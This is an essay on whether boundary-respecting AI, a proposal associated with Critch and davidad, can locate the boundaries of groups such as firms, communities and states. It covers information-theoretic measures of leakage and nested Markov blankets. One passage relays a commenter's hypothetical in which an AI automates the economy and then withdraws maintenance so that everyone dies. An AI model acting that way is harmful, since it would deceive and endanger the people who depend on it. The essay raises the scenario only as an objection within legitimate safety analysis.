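# Locating the boundaries of communities, institutions and cultures for boundary-respecting AI

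## Respecting boundaries, and why groups are harder than bodies

Boundary respect is a proposal from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Its advocates suggest that the first very powerful AI need not understand everything people value. It might be enough initially that the system does not break into the things whose integrity matters, such as a person's body and mind, and perhaps a household or a country. A boundary in this sense is whatever separates the inside of a person or group from the outside, so that influence passes only through certain channels. For example, news reaches a person through the eyes and ears, while a knife violates the boundary by cutting through the skin.

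A collective is a group that people treat as one thing, such as a family, firm, state, community or culture. Most collectives lack the fairly clear edges that bodies have. They overlap, they gain and lose members, and their members often disagree about who belongs. To respect a collective's boundary, an AI would first have to know where that boundary is, and it is an open question whether anyone can find that out without taking a side in a political dispute.

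### A thin goal

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, describes a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment. Critch gives six examples: a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. The last four enclose more than one person. Critch also treats a workplace and a country with a divided government as living systems, so groups were part of the idea from the start.

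Critch also insists that a boundary is more than an arbitrary constraint or a social norm, and that its place does not depend entirely on the subjective judgement of the living system inside it. Skin passes that test easily. It is less clear that a fence does, since it usually stands where a property deed puts it, or a national border, which moves when states sign a treaty. (Critch has since given the idea a formal definition in terms of measurable influence.)

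Why should boundaries matter so much? Critch's answer comes from bargaining theory, the branch of mathematics that tries to predict or recommend how two parties will split the gains from a deal. John Nash's solution, the best known, picks the deal that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the values the two parties put on the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are what each gets if the talks fail. Everything hangs on those fallback values, and the standard theory of rational choice does not supply them. It fixes a person's scale of value only up to stretching and shifting, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature, so the scale has no natural zero. Nor are the fallbacks constant in real life. If one party threatens the other during the talks, the other may go to the police, and the first party's fallback gets worse. Critch proposes that boundaries do the missing work: each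 side can walk away to a protected place, typically a home, and what it can do there sets its fallback. This works nicely for two people haggling. A company has no home to walk away to in quite this sense. It falls back on its staff, its contracts and its bank balance, and a determined rival may be able to reach all of them.

David Dalrymple, a British-funded AI safety researcher known as davidad, turned the idea into a candidate goal for AI. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a survey of who uses the concept, reproduces a January 2023 comment in which he called defending "the boundaries of existing sentient beings" his current favourite target. He thought it far less ambitious than "human values" and less evasive than corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin, whose explanation of davidad's plan the survey also excerpts, point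 out that cancer grows inside the boundary. An AI with such a narrow goal could protect people from violence and pandemics, but it would probably not cure their tumours.

Davidad states what he wants most fully in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a written exchange before a workshop on the subject. He agreed that if people could locate the important boundaries in the world and then somehow protect them, they would have much of what "safety" in AI safety ought to mean, though not all of it. Clean air and clean water, for instance, would need to be specified separately. He wrote that his ultimate aim was to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. He took this three-way division from the philosopher Garrett Cullity.

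Davidad's interviewer also asked whether the boundaries were those around humans, to some degree those around plants and animals, and "maybe nations, institutions, and other things". Davidad replied "yes, to first order". This is weak support for the idea that an AI should protect groups, because the question combined several claims and the interviewer was hesitant about nations. The rest of Davidad's reply is about whether to build the concept of a boundary into the way an AI models the world at every scale. Neither of them explained how an institution would come to be included. Davidad did say that he expected humans to help draw up the AI's inventory of what exists. If so, people would presumably decide which groups are in it, and the political argument would take place at that stage.

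One objection applies to the whole proposal, not only to groups. A commenter on the compilation imagines an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until humans have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone dies, even though the AI never crossed the boundary of anyone's body. The compiler replied that if the AI had promised its support, withdrawing it is a kind of theft, because a promise gives away part of the promiser. This may be right, but it expands a person's boundary to include whatever others have promised them, and each such addition makes the goal less thin.

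### Where the idea stands in 2026

Davidad went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funding agency ARIA. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59m and aims to let fleets of AI agents model and verify critical software and infrastructure. It is spending £22m on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. Its director, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that the programme changed course because frontier AI had advanced faster than the founders expected and international agreement on mathematically verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI had become less likely. The programme is not building a boundary-respecting AI, and Ammann does not list respect for boundaries among its aims. She does list as unsolved the problem of making safety specifications legitimate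 in the eyes of the people they affect, and anyone drawing up a list of protected groups would face the same problem. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reports that davidad has handed over the directorship and now advises the programme. His reasons for wanting a thin goal have weakened too. In *Dialogue*, a debate with Gabriel Alfour, he says that between 2016 and 2023 he took game-playing systems such as AlphaZero as strong evidence that an AI could be a brilliant strategist with no morals. A short list of prohibitions is attractive for a machine like that. He now thinks that the most efficient way to build a capable AI involves teaching it nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and that this makes alignment much easier than he had feared. Alfour disagrees, arguing that neither people nor language models have found a general account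 of the good. In Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad still puts the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he calls unacceptable.

In the conversation with Vals, davidad also says that individuals with no overlap are an important approximation for many purposes, but that all the value and meaning comes from the overlap between systems. If he is right, clean edges are a simplification even for persons, and a much rougher one for families and cultures. This does not refute the boundary proposal, but it does mean that as of 2026 its best-known advocate has put his hopes elsewhere, and that anyone who wants to extend it to groups will have to supply the argument missing from the exchange.

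### Finding an edge with statistics

Davidad and his interviewer agreed on the Markov blanket as a tool for locating boundaries. A Markov blanket is a set of variables such that, once their values are known, the inside and the outside are statistically independent.

The smallest example is a chain of three variables, Y → S → X. Let Y describe the outside, X the inside, and S the layer between them. Y influences S, S influences X, and Y has no other way of reaching X. Then S screens X from Y:

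P(X | S, Y) = P(X | S)

To someone who already knows S, learning Y makes no difference to what they should expect of X.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in the street (Y). A doorman reports the result (S) to the owner of the house, and the report is right nine times in ten. The owner's belief (X) matches the report nine times in ten and is otherwise the opposite. An observer who knows only that the coin landed heads should put the chance that the owner believes "heads" at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the coin landed tails, the chance is 0.18, so the street and the house are correlated. But if the observer also learns that the doorman said "heads", the chance is 0.9 however the coin landed.

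Now suppose that one time in ten the owner ignores the doorman and looks out of the window. Given a report of "heads", the chance that the owner believes the coin landed heads is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 if it did, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if it landed tails. The doorman alone is no longer a Markov blanket, because the coin can affect the owner's belief through the window even when the doorman's report is known.

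This appeals to AI safety because a leak of this kind closely resembles an intrusion. But the equation holds equally well when influence runs from inside to outside, so it doesn't distinguish acting on the world from being acted upon. It also doesn't detect deception at the boundary, because a lie passes through S just as an honest report does, much as poison can enter through the mouth.

A crossing is any passage through a boundary, and a violation is a crossing that the bounded party has not accepted. In Davidad's example, a patient may agree to let a surgeon cut through the skin to remove a tumour, but an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the operation. He hoped that Critch's "boundary protocols", rules for crossing with permission, would handle such cases, but did not see how to work out the mathematics.

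### Five questions

An AI with instructions to respect the boundaries of collectives would need answers to five questions.

- Which collectives count?
- Who is in them?
- What belongs to them besides people?
- What counts as a crossing?
- Who may consent to one?

The questions about a collective's boundary are easier to answer for a single human body, if we read "collective" as "thing with a boundary". Nearly everyone would count a living adult as one. One person is inside the boundary, and there is little else to argue over, except perhaps a pacemaker or an artificial leg. A stab wound is a crossing and a glance from across the street is not, or at least not one that anybody minds. The person whose body it is may consent to a crossing.

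A commenter on davidad's exchange lists several hard cases, such as when a fetus gets a boundary of its own, whether euthanasia is always a violation, and how much of a toxin one person may give another, given that everyone exhales carbon dioxide around other people and a little alcohol seems fine. People disagree bitterly about some of these. But the five questions are easy to answer for a healthy adult walking down the street, because a single physical object, the skin, marks who is inside, most of what belongs to them and most of what counts as getting in, and the person can usually speak for themselves.

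Now take an imaginary family bakery, which Rosa founded forty years ago. She has retired and given away her shares, but she comes in every morning and the staff still do what she says. Her eldest daughter owns 60% of the company. Her two sons own 20% each, and one of them lives abroad and has not visited the bakery in years. A son-in-law runs the night shift but owns no shares. There are twenty other employees. A supermarket chain is considering buying the company and has asked an AI to value it.

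It is unclear which collective the AI should respect. The company and the family are two candidates, and the night shift, after twenty years together, may well be a third. Their memberships overlap but are not the same. Even if the AI settles on "the bakery", it still has to work out who belongs to it. The share register lists the absent son but not Rosa, while anyone who watched the building for a month would include Rosa and leave out the son. Whether the son-in-law belongs depends on whether the bakery is a piece of property, a workplace or a branch of the family, and a divorce might change the answer.

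Deciding what belongs to the bakery is no easier. The ovens presumably do, but the recipe for the rye loaf may exist only in Rosa's head. The surname over the door also belongs to many cousins who have never baked. The customers' loyalty is worth more than the ovens, but nobody can physically secure it.

If the AI copied the recipe file from the office computer, most people would call it a break-in. But the chain could also hire away the son-in-law, who knows the recipe by heart, open a cheaper shop across the road, or quietly persuade the younger son to sell. Any of these could ruin the bakery more surely than the theft, and all of them are ordinary commerce. As the commenter on the compilation observes, people intrude on the boundaries of organisations and communities all the time. An AI could hardly act at all if it treated every such effect as a violation, though looking only at locks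 and passwords would miss most of the ways a firm can be ruined.

The last problem is deciding whose consent counts, which barely comes up with a patient and a surgeon. The AI asks permission to read the bakery's accounts. The daughter says yes and her two brothers say no. The answer is yes if votes are counted by shares, 60 to 40, but no if they are counted by siblings, two to one. If the staff have a say, there are twenty-one more people to ask, and if Rosa has a say, the staff will probably follow her. The AI can't choose how to count until it has decided who is in the bakery and what kind of thing the bakery is, so a mistake about membership leads to a mistake about permission.

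A company is also one of the most clearly defined collectives, with a register, a founding date and an address, all of which a culture lacks. The commenter on davidad's exchange made a similar distinction between boundaries that intuition expects to be unique and those that vary with law and custom, such as property rights or the sovereignty of a community. For the second kind, somebody has to choose among the candidates. The commenter suggested starting from the boundaries that the law already protects.

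Three views give competing answers to the five questions. On the causal view, a group's boundary is a fact about how influence flows, and an AI with enough data could find it much as a biologist finds a membrane. An AI that watched the bakery would place Rosa inside its boundary. On the rule-based view, belonging to a firm or a nation consists in satisfying a membership rule that people accept, so tracking influence can't settle who belongs, and Rosa is outside unless some rule or custom includes her. Normative individualism holds that groups matter morally only through what happens to individuals. On this view the bakery has no claim of its own, and the AI should ask what Rosa, her children and the night shift each stand to lose. The causal and rule-based views disagree about whether a group has a boundary before anyone has made a rule. Individualists disagree with anyone who thinks a group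 can be wronged when none of its members is.

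## The view that a group's boundary is a causal fact

On the causal view, people who want quite different things could all measure a boundary and get the same answer. Suppose a supermarket chain wants to buy Rosa's bakery. The chain can find out whether the recipe file is behind a password and who has keys to the building, and so can Rosa's lawyer, a judge or an AI. By contrast, the chain can only guess what Rosa prefers from what she says and does, and she may be bluffing.

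Critch (2022) argues in *«Boundaries», Part 3b* that outsiders can often observe a boundary by counting the bits that two sets of variables share, but can observe a preference only indirectly, through behaviour. This is the main reason he expects boundaries to play a special part in bargaining and social contracts. He has groups in mind as well as persons, and his examples include moving money from one company to another without the permission of "the relevant stakeholders" and destroying a park to build a road. He thinks the same mathematics can describe the boundaries of a company's account and of a park.

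In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), which contains his formal definition, Critch offers a conjecture about why people might respect a boundary merely because they can all measure it. He suggests that when many living systems end up side by side, standard protocols for respecting boundaries tend to emerge, because parties with little else in common converge more easily on a rule that they can state in terms all of them understand. He calls this speculation but thinks there is a theorem in it. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he compares a rule against entering a home without consent with a rule that everyone should copy each season's fashions. Many people feel that the fashion rule is shallower, and Critch believes this is because the other rule concerns a boundary. A reviewer of that essay found the general idea somewhat plausible but thought that Critch had so far produced little compelling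 mathematics to support it.

The argument is a better account of how people could keep an agreement than of why they would make one. Two governments can agree exactly where a river runs and still go to war over the land on the other side. But if they agree not to cross it, each can see whether the other has complied, which is much harder with a promise to respect each other's values.

Someone who takes the causal view can accept that rules create many boundaries, provided that those boundaries can then be measured. A sceptic will point out that one company's account is separate from another's only because the bank's software blocks unauthorised transfers, and that the software does so because the law requires it. This is true, but it is compatible with the causal view, just as a dam holds back water even though engineers put it where a plan specified.

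### The definition

Critch defines a living system as (a) a part of the world, with (b) a boundary that approximately separates an interior from everything else, where (c) the boundary divides into features that direct influence outward and features that direct it inward, and (d) the boundary and interior together make decisions that perpetuate these four properties.

To make this precise, he treats the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on in which the future depends on the past only through the present. Each state is the world in full detail, not anyone's summary of it. He then splits the state into four parts, leaving nothing out and counting nothing twice:

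- **V**, the viscera, is the interior. In the bakery it would include the recipes, the accounts, and what the staff know and intend.
- **A**, the active boundary, consists of features that the interior mainly controls, such as prices, payments and the bread in the window.
- **P**, the passive boundary, consists of features that the outside mainly controls, such as the order inbox, the telephone and the delivery hatch.
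- **E**, the environment, is the rest of the world.

These parts need not be regions of space. The bakery's accounts may sit on a server in another country.

If the boundary is perfect, the environment can affect V and A from one moment to the next only through P, and the viscera can affect E and P only through A. Critch's name for this arrangement is a directed Markov blanket. Real boundaries are only approximately like this, so he measures how far they fall short, using mutual information. This is the average number of bits that learning one thing reveals about another, where one bit is the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. I(X; Y | Z) stands for what Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. The two measures are then

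Infiltration = Agg I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfiltration = Agg I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

where Agg combines the values for all moments t, for instance by averaging them or taking the largest.

Suppose a forecaster knows everything about the bakery's interior and boundary at noon and wants to predict its interior and its actions a moment later. Infiltration is how many bits better the forecast gets if the forecaster also learns about the outside world. Learning about a thief in the cellar would improve the forecast, but learning about a customer's telephone order wouldn't, because the call is already in P. Exfiltration is how much better a forecaster who knows the outside and the boundary could predict those two if they also knew the interior. A hidden microphone in the office would raise it. The choice of Agg matters because a firm that suffers one devastating burglary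 in ten years has a tiny average infiltration but a large maximum.

The last part of the definition concerns decisions. Critch's decision rule takes the present V, A and P and returns probabilities for the next V and A. The rule only has to describe what the system does, even if it is a bad rule or nobody has written it down. Because it leaves out E, it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. A living system survives, in this sense, as long as its own decisions don't stop the rule from describing it well. The definition is deliberately circular, because the system's decisions have to preserve the features that make it a system with decisions.

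Critch also uses the rule to separate crossings from violations. He imagines two paramecia, single-celled organisms, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Information crosses each membrane, but neither organism is violated if each opened up according to its own decision rule.

Scott Garrabrant, whose work on Cartesian frames is close to Critch's, commented that the essay made a real advance by separating the two directions of influence. But he doubted that every feature of a boundary belongs on one side or the other, since some seem to be controlled by both the interior and the environment, or by neither. Critch replied that one could assign each feature by its Shapley value, a standard way of dividing the credit for a joint result. Garrabrant found this too approximate. Groups have many features that are hard to assign. For example, if a bakery's staff elect half of its works council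 and the owners appoint the other half, the council is hard to place whether the staff or the owners are the interior.

The claim that outsiders can verify a boundary has a more serious problem. An observer has to know V to calculate infiltration, because the formula measures what someone who already knows the interior could still learn. But if exfiltration is zero, outsiders learn about the interior only through its actions. So the better a group keeps its secrets, the less an outsider can check whether anyone is interfering with it. An auditor with full access could check if the group gave permission, and a surveillance system could check without permission, but it would violate the boundary.

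The result also depends on which histories the observer averages over. If nobody tries the back door during the observation period, it gets the same score whether or not it is locked.

### A firm and its contractor

A small example shows what happens when someone uses leakage to decide who is in a group. Each month, a firm chooses between two plans by copying a bit that a contractor held privately the month before. The contractor copies a client's bit half the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin. The client's bit is a new fair coin toss every month, so the contractor's bit is equally random. No official channel connects any of them, so P is empty.

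If we draw the boundary around the firm alone, the firm's present state gives no information about its next plan. Also knowing the contractor's bit lets us predict the plan with certainty, so infiltration is 1 bit.

Now draw the boundary around the firm and the contractor together. The firm's next plan is no longer a surprise, since it depends on something inside. The contractor's next bit still depends on the client. It matches the client's present bit with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, so to someone who knows the client's bit it still carries

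−(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) ≈ 0.81 bits

of uncertainty, instead of the full 1 bit. Infiltration is the difference, about 0.19 bits. If the client comes inside too, nothing relevant remains outside, and infiltration is 0.

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, worked out the general bookkeeping while looking for an automatic way to detect individuals, from cells to societies, in measurements taken over time. Their measure of "non-closure" is the same as infiltration when there is no passive boundary. When the edge expands to take in a new part,

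new leakage = old leakage − influence now internal + influence newly exposed

For the contractor this gives 1 − 1 + 0.19. But if the contractor also kept exact copies of two other clients' bits, including the contractor would raise the firm's leakage from 1 bit to about 2.19. Mutual information is never negative, though, and it is zero when nothing lies outside the boundary. So if least leakage is the only test, no boundary does better than one drawn around everything.

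Infiltration can also be zero for other reasons. A sealed archive that nobody reads or alters has none because it never changes. *The information theory of individuality*, the 2020 journal version of Krakauer's paper, warns that a system at the measure's minimum is completely insensitive to its surroundings and in no real sense adaptive. Relabeling the contractor as the firm's passive boundary also reduces the firm's leakage to zero. The label fits Critch's description of P well enough, since the client and chance control the contractor's bit. The contractor then counts as the firm's input channel instead of an intruder, although nothing about the firm, the client or the contractor has changed.

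Part (d) of Critch's definition requires a system that perpetuates itself, so he does not propose minimising leakage alone. As it stands, though, this requirement doesn't exclude the whole world. The world's "decision rule" is the laws of nature, which describe it perfectly, and nothing can leak in because nothing is outside it. Requiring something outside the boundary for the system to act on would barely help. Infiltration cannot exceed the information in whatever remains outside, so the world minus a single coin leaks at most one bit per step. Some further rule, about size or purpose, is needed to keep the boundary from spreading.

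### Where to stop

Krakauer and colleagues propose adding parts to a system for as long as this improves its ability to predict its own future. They call this ability autonomy, and one version of it is the mutual information between the system's present state and its next one. But they also show that autonomy never falls when a system grows. The firm alone has an autonomy of 0 bits, the firm and the contractor together have 1, and all three parties have about 1.19. Adding a traffic light that alternates between red and green raises autonomy to 2.19, even though the light is unrelated to any of them.

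Krakauer and colleagues plainly don't want this. They remark that including a second person's limbs is unlikely to improve anyone's predictions about the first. That is right if the first person is what we are trying to predict, but then we have picked out the individual before starting. (Critics of Markov blankets make a similar charge, that the method presupposes an inside.)

Dividing by the number of members is a simple way to penalise size:

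| Inside the boundary | Infiltration (bits) | Autonomy (bits) | Autonomy per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm and contractor | 0.19 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Firm, contractor and client | 0 | 1.19 | 0.40 |

The firm and the contractor now score higher. One could exclude traffic lights as well by counting only the prediction that the whole provides beyond what its parts provide individually. This would not change the figures here.

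In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) applied a size-adjusted score of this kind to a simulated ecosystem in which each species' fitness depends on the populations of the others. For each mutation rate, they ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations and scored 10,000 combinations of species at every group size. At low mutation rates, the score peaked at groups of five or six species, well short of the whole ecosystem. At a mutation rate of 0.04, groups of three scored highest. Slightly above that rate, single species scored highest, and beyond about 0.05 no stable populations survived.

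This is good evidence that a penalty for size can produce an intermediate size without anyone choosing it in advance. It is weaker evidence about human groups. The peak is an average over many combinations, so it gives a typical size but doesn't identify the members. It also moved when the mutation rate changed. Dividing by the number of members requires someone to have counted them already. Accounts of nested blankets have the same requirement, because they build a group's edge from the edges of its members. If the contractor is an agency of ten people, the middle row of the table has eleven members and its score falls to 0.09.

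The best reply to the argument from the trivial minimum is that one should look for a sharp drop in leakage instead of the minimum. In the example, including the contractor removes 0.81 bits of leakage and including the client removes only 0.19, so the natural boundary lies between them. This seems sensible, because a contractor whose private judgement settles every plan is in effect the firm's planner. But the sharpness of the drop depends on how often the contractor copies the client. If the contractor did so eight times in ten, leakage would fall from 1 to 0.53 to 0, in two nearly equal steps. If the contractor always copied the client, leakage would not drop until the client was included.

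Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, develops a more careful version of the reply for cellular automata, grids of cells that all update by the same fixed rule. Such a grid has no labelled objects, and Doubrovinski notes that without some constraint the whole configuration would trivially be one individual. Doubrovinski proposes altering a patch of the grid and seeing where the alteration shows up later. If changes to one patch leave almost no trace in another, the two are separate individuals, even when their contents are identical. This test also deals with the unlocked back door, because the observer makes changes instead of waiting for them to happen. The test's strictness depends on a threshold in bits, so Doubrovinski grades a split by the range of thresholds over which it persists.

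In one well-known automaton, a cell switches on when an odd number of its four neighbours are on. Doubrovinski proves that a square pattern with sides of q cells splits into four separate individuals within q steps, and that the four remain distinct over a range of thresholds about q² bits wide. For a ten-by-ten square, that range is about a hundred bits, the full information content of the square. A division that robust is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the chosen threshold. However, Doubrovinski also proves that all windows of a given shape in this automaton are equally self-contained, so no patch is a better candidate for an individual than the one beside it. The test can show clearly that the four descendants are separate without showing that the original square was special.

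According to Doubrovinski, the grid lacks a membrane that maintains itself. If a membrane is just a pattern of cells, almost any random disturbance will open it. If the laws of the grid make the membrane unbreakable, anyone can read the enclosed regions off the wiring diagram without measuring information. An interesting case needs a membrane that can break and that the system then repairs. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a 2023 plain-language account of Critch's definition, similarly says that everyone's boundary leaks, but that humans actively work to reduce the leakage.

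Many groups also repair their own boundaries. After a burglary a firm changes its locks, and after a leak a ministry changes its passwords. The trio of firm, contractor and client doesn't repair itself. If the client leaves, the contractor finds another one, and nobody tries to put the trio back together. Of the rules for stopping the boundary from spreading, self-repair is the most convincing and the closest to what Critch intended by part (d).

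But an AI that used this view to decide whom to protect would favour the strong. A secret police force repairs its boundary very well, while a scattered minority whose archive has burned down, and who can't afford another, hardly repairs its boundary at all. One commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* asked what happens to the boundary of a dying person who loses agency over several years. The worry is greater for communities, because outsiders have often caused their decline. An AI that protected only self-repairing boundaries would stop protecting a community just when it could no longer defend itself.

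### A state with two governments

Critch prefers to speak of living systems rather than agents, partly because a country can have a divided government. Suppose its president and parliament each claim to be the lawful government. The president has the army and the embassies, and the parliament has the central bank and most of the civil service.

A theory based on preferences would have to identify what this country wants, but the country may have no consistent preferences. Critch's definition avoids this problem because its decision rule only has to give probabilities for what happens next, which can be as predictable in a stalemate as in a dictatorship. If foreign influence reaches the country only through its customs posts, embassies and news media, the country has a tight boundary even if its leaders quarrel bitterly.

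It is less clear that leakage can show whether there is one country here or two. Suppose the president's camp and the parliament's camp each have one bit of policy, both bits start as independent coin tosses, and each camp always copies the other's last move. The president's camp alone then has an infiltration of 1 bit, and the two camps together have 0, so they look like one system. If each camp instead ignores the other and repeats its own last move, infiltration is 0 for each camp and for the pair, so one boundary fits as well as two.

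Judged by leakage, open war would make the two sides look more united. Armies in the field respond to each other hour by hour, while two friendly provinces may barely affect each other from one month to the next, so this test would group the armies together and separate the provinces. An analyst could avoid this by counting each army's scouts and radar as part of its passive boundary, so that news of the enemy arrives through that boundary. Each army would then have a tight boundary of its own, but the analyst has to decide to treat the two armies separately before assigning the scouts to either.

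Part (d) doesn't settle the matter, because Critch assesses a decision rule over a stretch of time. If the country stays united from March to May and breaks up in June, its decisions perpetuate its boundary over the spring but destroy it over the year. An AI that had to respect the country's boundary in May would need to know which period to use, and the two governments would probably give it different answers.

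Then the president invites a neighbouring state to send troops, and the parliament calls it an invasion. On Critch's account of the paramecia, crossing a system's boundary is not a violation if the crossing accords with that system's decision rule. If the system is the whole country, its rule describes everything that people inside it do, including the president's guards when they open the border, so almost any intrusion with an accomplice on the inside would count as accepted. If the system is the parliament and the institutions loyal to it, the troops' entry is a violation. An outside observer could record all the troops and information that crossed the border and still not know which of these systems the AI is supposed to respect.

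## Groups as individuals at a larger scale

If a village or a firm is an individual in the same sense as a person, only bigger, a method that finds the edge of a person should also find the edge of the group. Researchers in two fields have tried to show that groups are individuals in this sense. Neuroscientists and engineers treat a group as one large perceiver and actor, while a team of complexity scientists looks for anything that carries information from its own past into its future. If either approach works, it supports the causal view, because neither uses rules, recognition or consent to define a group.

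### Blankets made of blankets

Active inference is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's account of how living systems perceive and act to keep their sensations predictable. Someone who feels colder than expected can revise the expectation or put on a coat. Either response reduces what Friston calls variational free energy, an upper limit on how surprising the sensations are under the system's own model of the world. The account assumes that the system has a Markov blanket, but not that it has a body. In the interview *Karl Friston — Functioning Brains and Psychotic Societies*, Friston says the "things" active inference describes could be people, communities, political in-groups or countries.

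An engineering paper by de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, explains how several blankets combine into one. De Vries hopes to build teams of robots this way, and begins with a list of N agents. Each agent i has internal states sᵢ, sensory states yᵢ, control states uᵢ and external states xᵢ. The sensory and control states form the agent's blanket, and they correspond to the passive and active parts of Critch's directed blanket. De Vries then divides everything except the internal states into an outward-facing part, which deals with the world beyond the group, and an inward-facing part, which deals with other members. For the group as a whole,

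blanket = all the yᵢ(out) and uᵢ(out)

interior = all the sᵢ, yᵢ(in), uᵢ(in) and xᵢ(in)

environment = all the xᵢ(out)

At a bakery counter, an assistant hears a customer ask for six rolls and shouts the order to the baker in the back. If the assistant and the baker form a group, the assistant hears the customer through outward-facing senses. The shout is an inward-facing action, and the baker hears it through inward-facing senses. The air that carries the shout is external to each of them but internal to the group. The order enters the group only once, at the counter.

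The group now has the same four kinds of states as a single agent, so one can repeat the construction with firms as members. Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2020) believe that this structure recurs "from cells to societies" (*Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*).

De Vries claims only that a group can be described as one agent under three conditions:

- **Coupling only through blankets.** Members influence one another through their actions, their shared surroundings and their senses, never directly from one interior to another.
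- **Separation of timescales.** Each member's own inference runs faster than the influence between members, so that rapid fluctuations average out.
- **A collective steady state.** The group and its surroundings keep visiting the same range of states, with stable probabilities.

If all three hold, the group's interior and its actions tend to move towards its more probable states, as an individual's do. This is a theoretical result, and de Vries presents no benchmark comparisons.

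### A firm, a city and a language community

People meet the condition on coupling in one obvious respect. No brain is directly connected to another, so colleagues, neighbours and fellow speakers can influence one another only through what they do and perceive. But it is hard to separate what members perceive of each other from what they perceive of the outside world. A firm's list of members includes each employee as a whole person, so its blanket includes whatever staff see and hear on their days off. A city's blanket includes every phone on which a resident talks to someone elsewhere. In a minority language community where nearly everyone is bilingual, members hear each other and outsiders through the same ears, often in the same conversation, so almost everyone is part of the boundary.

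One could count roles instead of whole people, such as the assistant at the counter during opening hours. That gives the firm a neater blanket, but it relies on job descriptions, which are rules.

De Vries also needs the first condition to guarantee that the outward-facing states screen the group's interior from the world. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) challenges the inference from missing links to a blanket, using two standard models of systems out of equilibrium. To see how the inference can fail, suppose a bakery tosses a coin every morning to choose between two price lists, and the staff and the customers each remember only yesterday's list. The list is all that connects them. Yet someone who knows today's list can still work out what the staff remember from what the customers remember. The interior and the outside therefore share one bit of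 information even when the blanket is known. Critch's infiltration is zero here because it measures influence from one moment to the next, so the two kinds of blanket can give different answers about whether a group has a proper edge.

The timescale condition requires each member to think faster than the members affect one another. Slow change in the group as a whole is not enough. A language changes over generations, but its speakers answer each other within a fraction of a second, about as fast as they can think, so a language community fails the condition as stated. A firm whose departments exchange monthly reports passes, though its night shift, whose workers shout to each other as they work, probably does not. A city includes both fast and slow interactions, since drivers react to each other instantly while households respond to rising rents over years.

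The steady-state condition fits an old bakery that makes the same bread every day better than a start-up or a firm going bankrupt. It also covers the surroundings, so a firm in a collapsing market fails it even if the firm itself stays the same. Cities have daily and weekly rhythms but grow or empty over decades, and languages change without returning to their earlier forms. Most of these groups might meet the condition over ten years, but hardly any would over two hundred. This may be the least damaging failure, however. *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) states that versions of Friston's theory that work with whole histories instead of momentary states do not need a steady state.

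A defender of nested blankets can claim that a city's blanket does not change as commuters come and go, much as a body keeps its skin while replacing its cells. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) offers a way to make this precise by defining a type of object through the statistics of its blanket over time. Under this definition, a city remains the same type of object if its trains, freight and phone calls keep the same patterns, whoever is on the trains. But the definition is specific to an environment, so the same city under siege could count as a different type.

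The claim about commuters does not follow from de Vries's construction. If a commuter counts as a member, the city's blanket extends to the commuter's home in the suburbs every evening. If the commuter doesn't count, colleagues in the same office deal with an outsider all day, and their side of each conversation belongs to the blanket. If the commuter is a member only from eight to five, the blanket changes twice a day. It stays constant only if we describe the city by its stations, streets and jobs and ignore which people fill them. But then someone could evict the residents street by street and replace them with people who have similar habits, and an AI guarding the blanket would detect no change.

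It is also unclear whether a city's edge lies near its official limits. Batty (2023) writes in *The boundary problem* that studying a system formally requires a boundary beyond which the system has no substantial impact on its wider context. Commuting is evidence that a city has a substantial impact on the towns around it.

### What simulated groups can do

Simulations can show whether anything like group-level inference happens. In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) complain that earlier modellers built the outcome into their models, either by making agents expect to play a part in a larger whole or by putting them in a world containing only each other. They wanted to see what individual abilities would make a collective succeed without these assumptions.

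Kaufmann and colleagues simulated two agents looking for food on a ring of 60 cells. Neither agent knows its own position. They share one target, and each also has a private target. One agent senses food well and the other very badly. The researchers switched two abilities on and off. Theory of mind lets the weak agent work out its own position by watching its partner, while goal alignment makes both agents give up their private targets. The researchers ran the simulation 180 times for each of the four combinations, from random starting positions.

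To score the collective, they imagined many copies of the pair and calculated

F = D(q ‖ p)

where q is the actual distribution of the agents' positions relative to the food, p is the distribution that the system "expects", with agents close to the food, and D measures how far apart the two are. A lower F means a better collective. Theory of mind alone helped the weak agent but did not appear to help the collective. Goal alignment alone clearly helped the collective, although the weak agent reached its target more slowly than it did with theory of mind. With both abilities, the weak agent and the collective did well.

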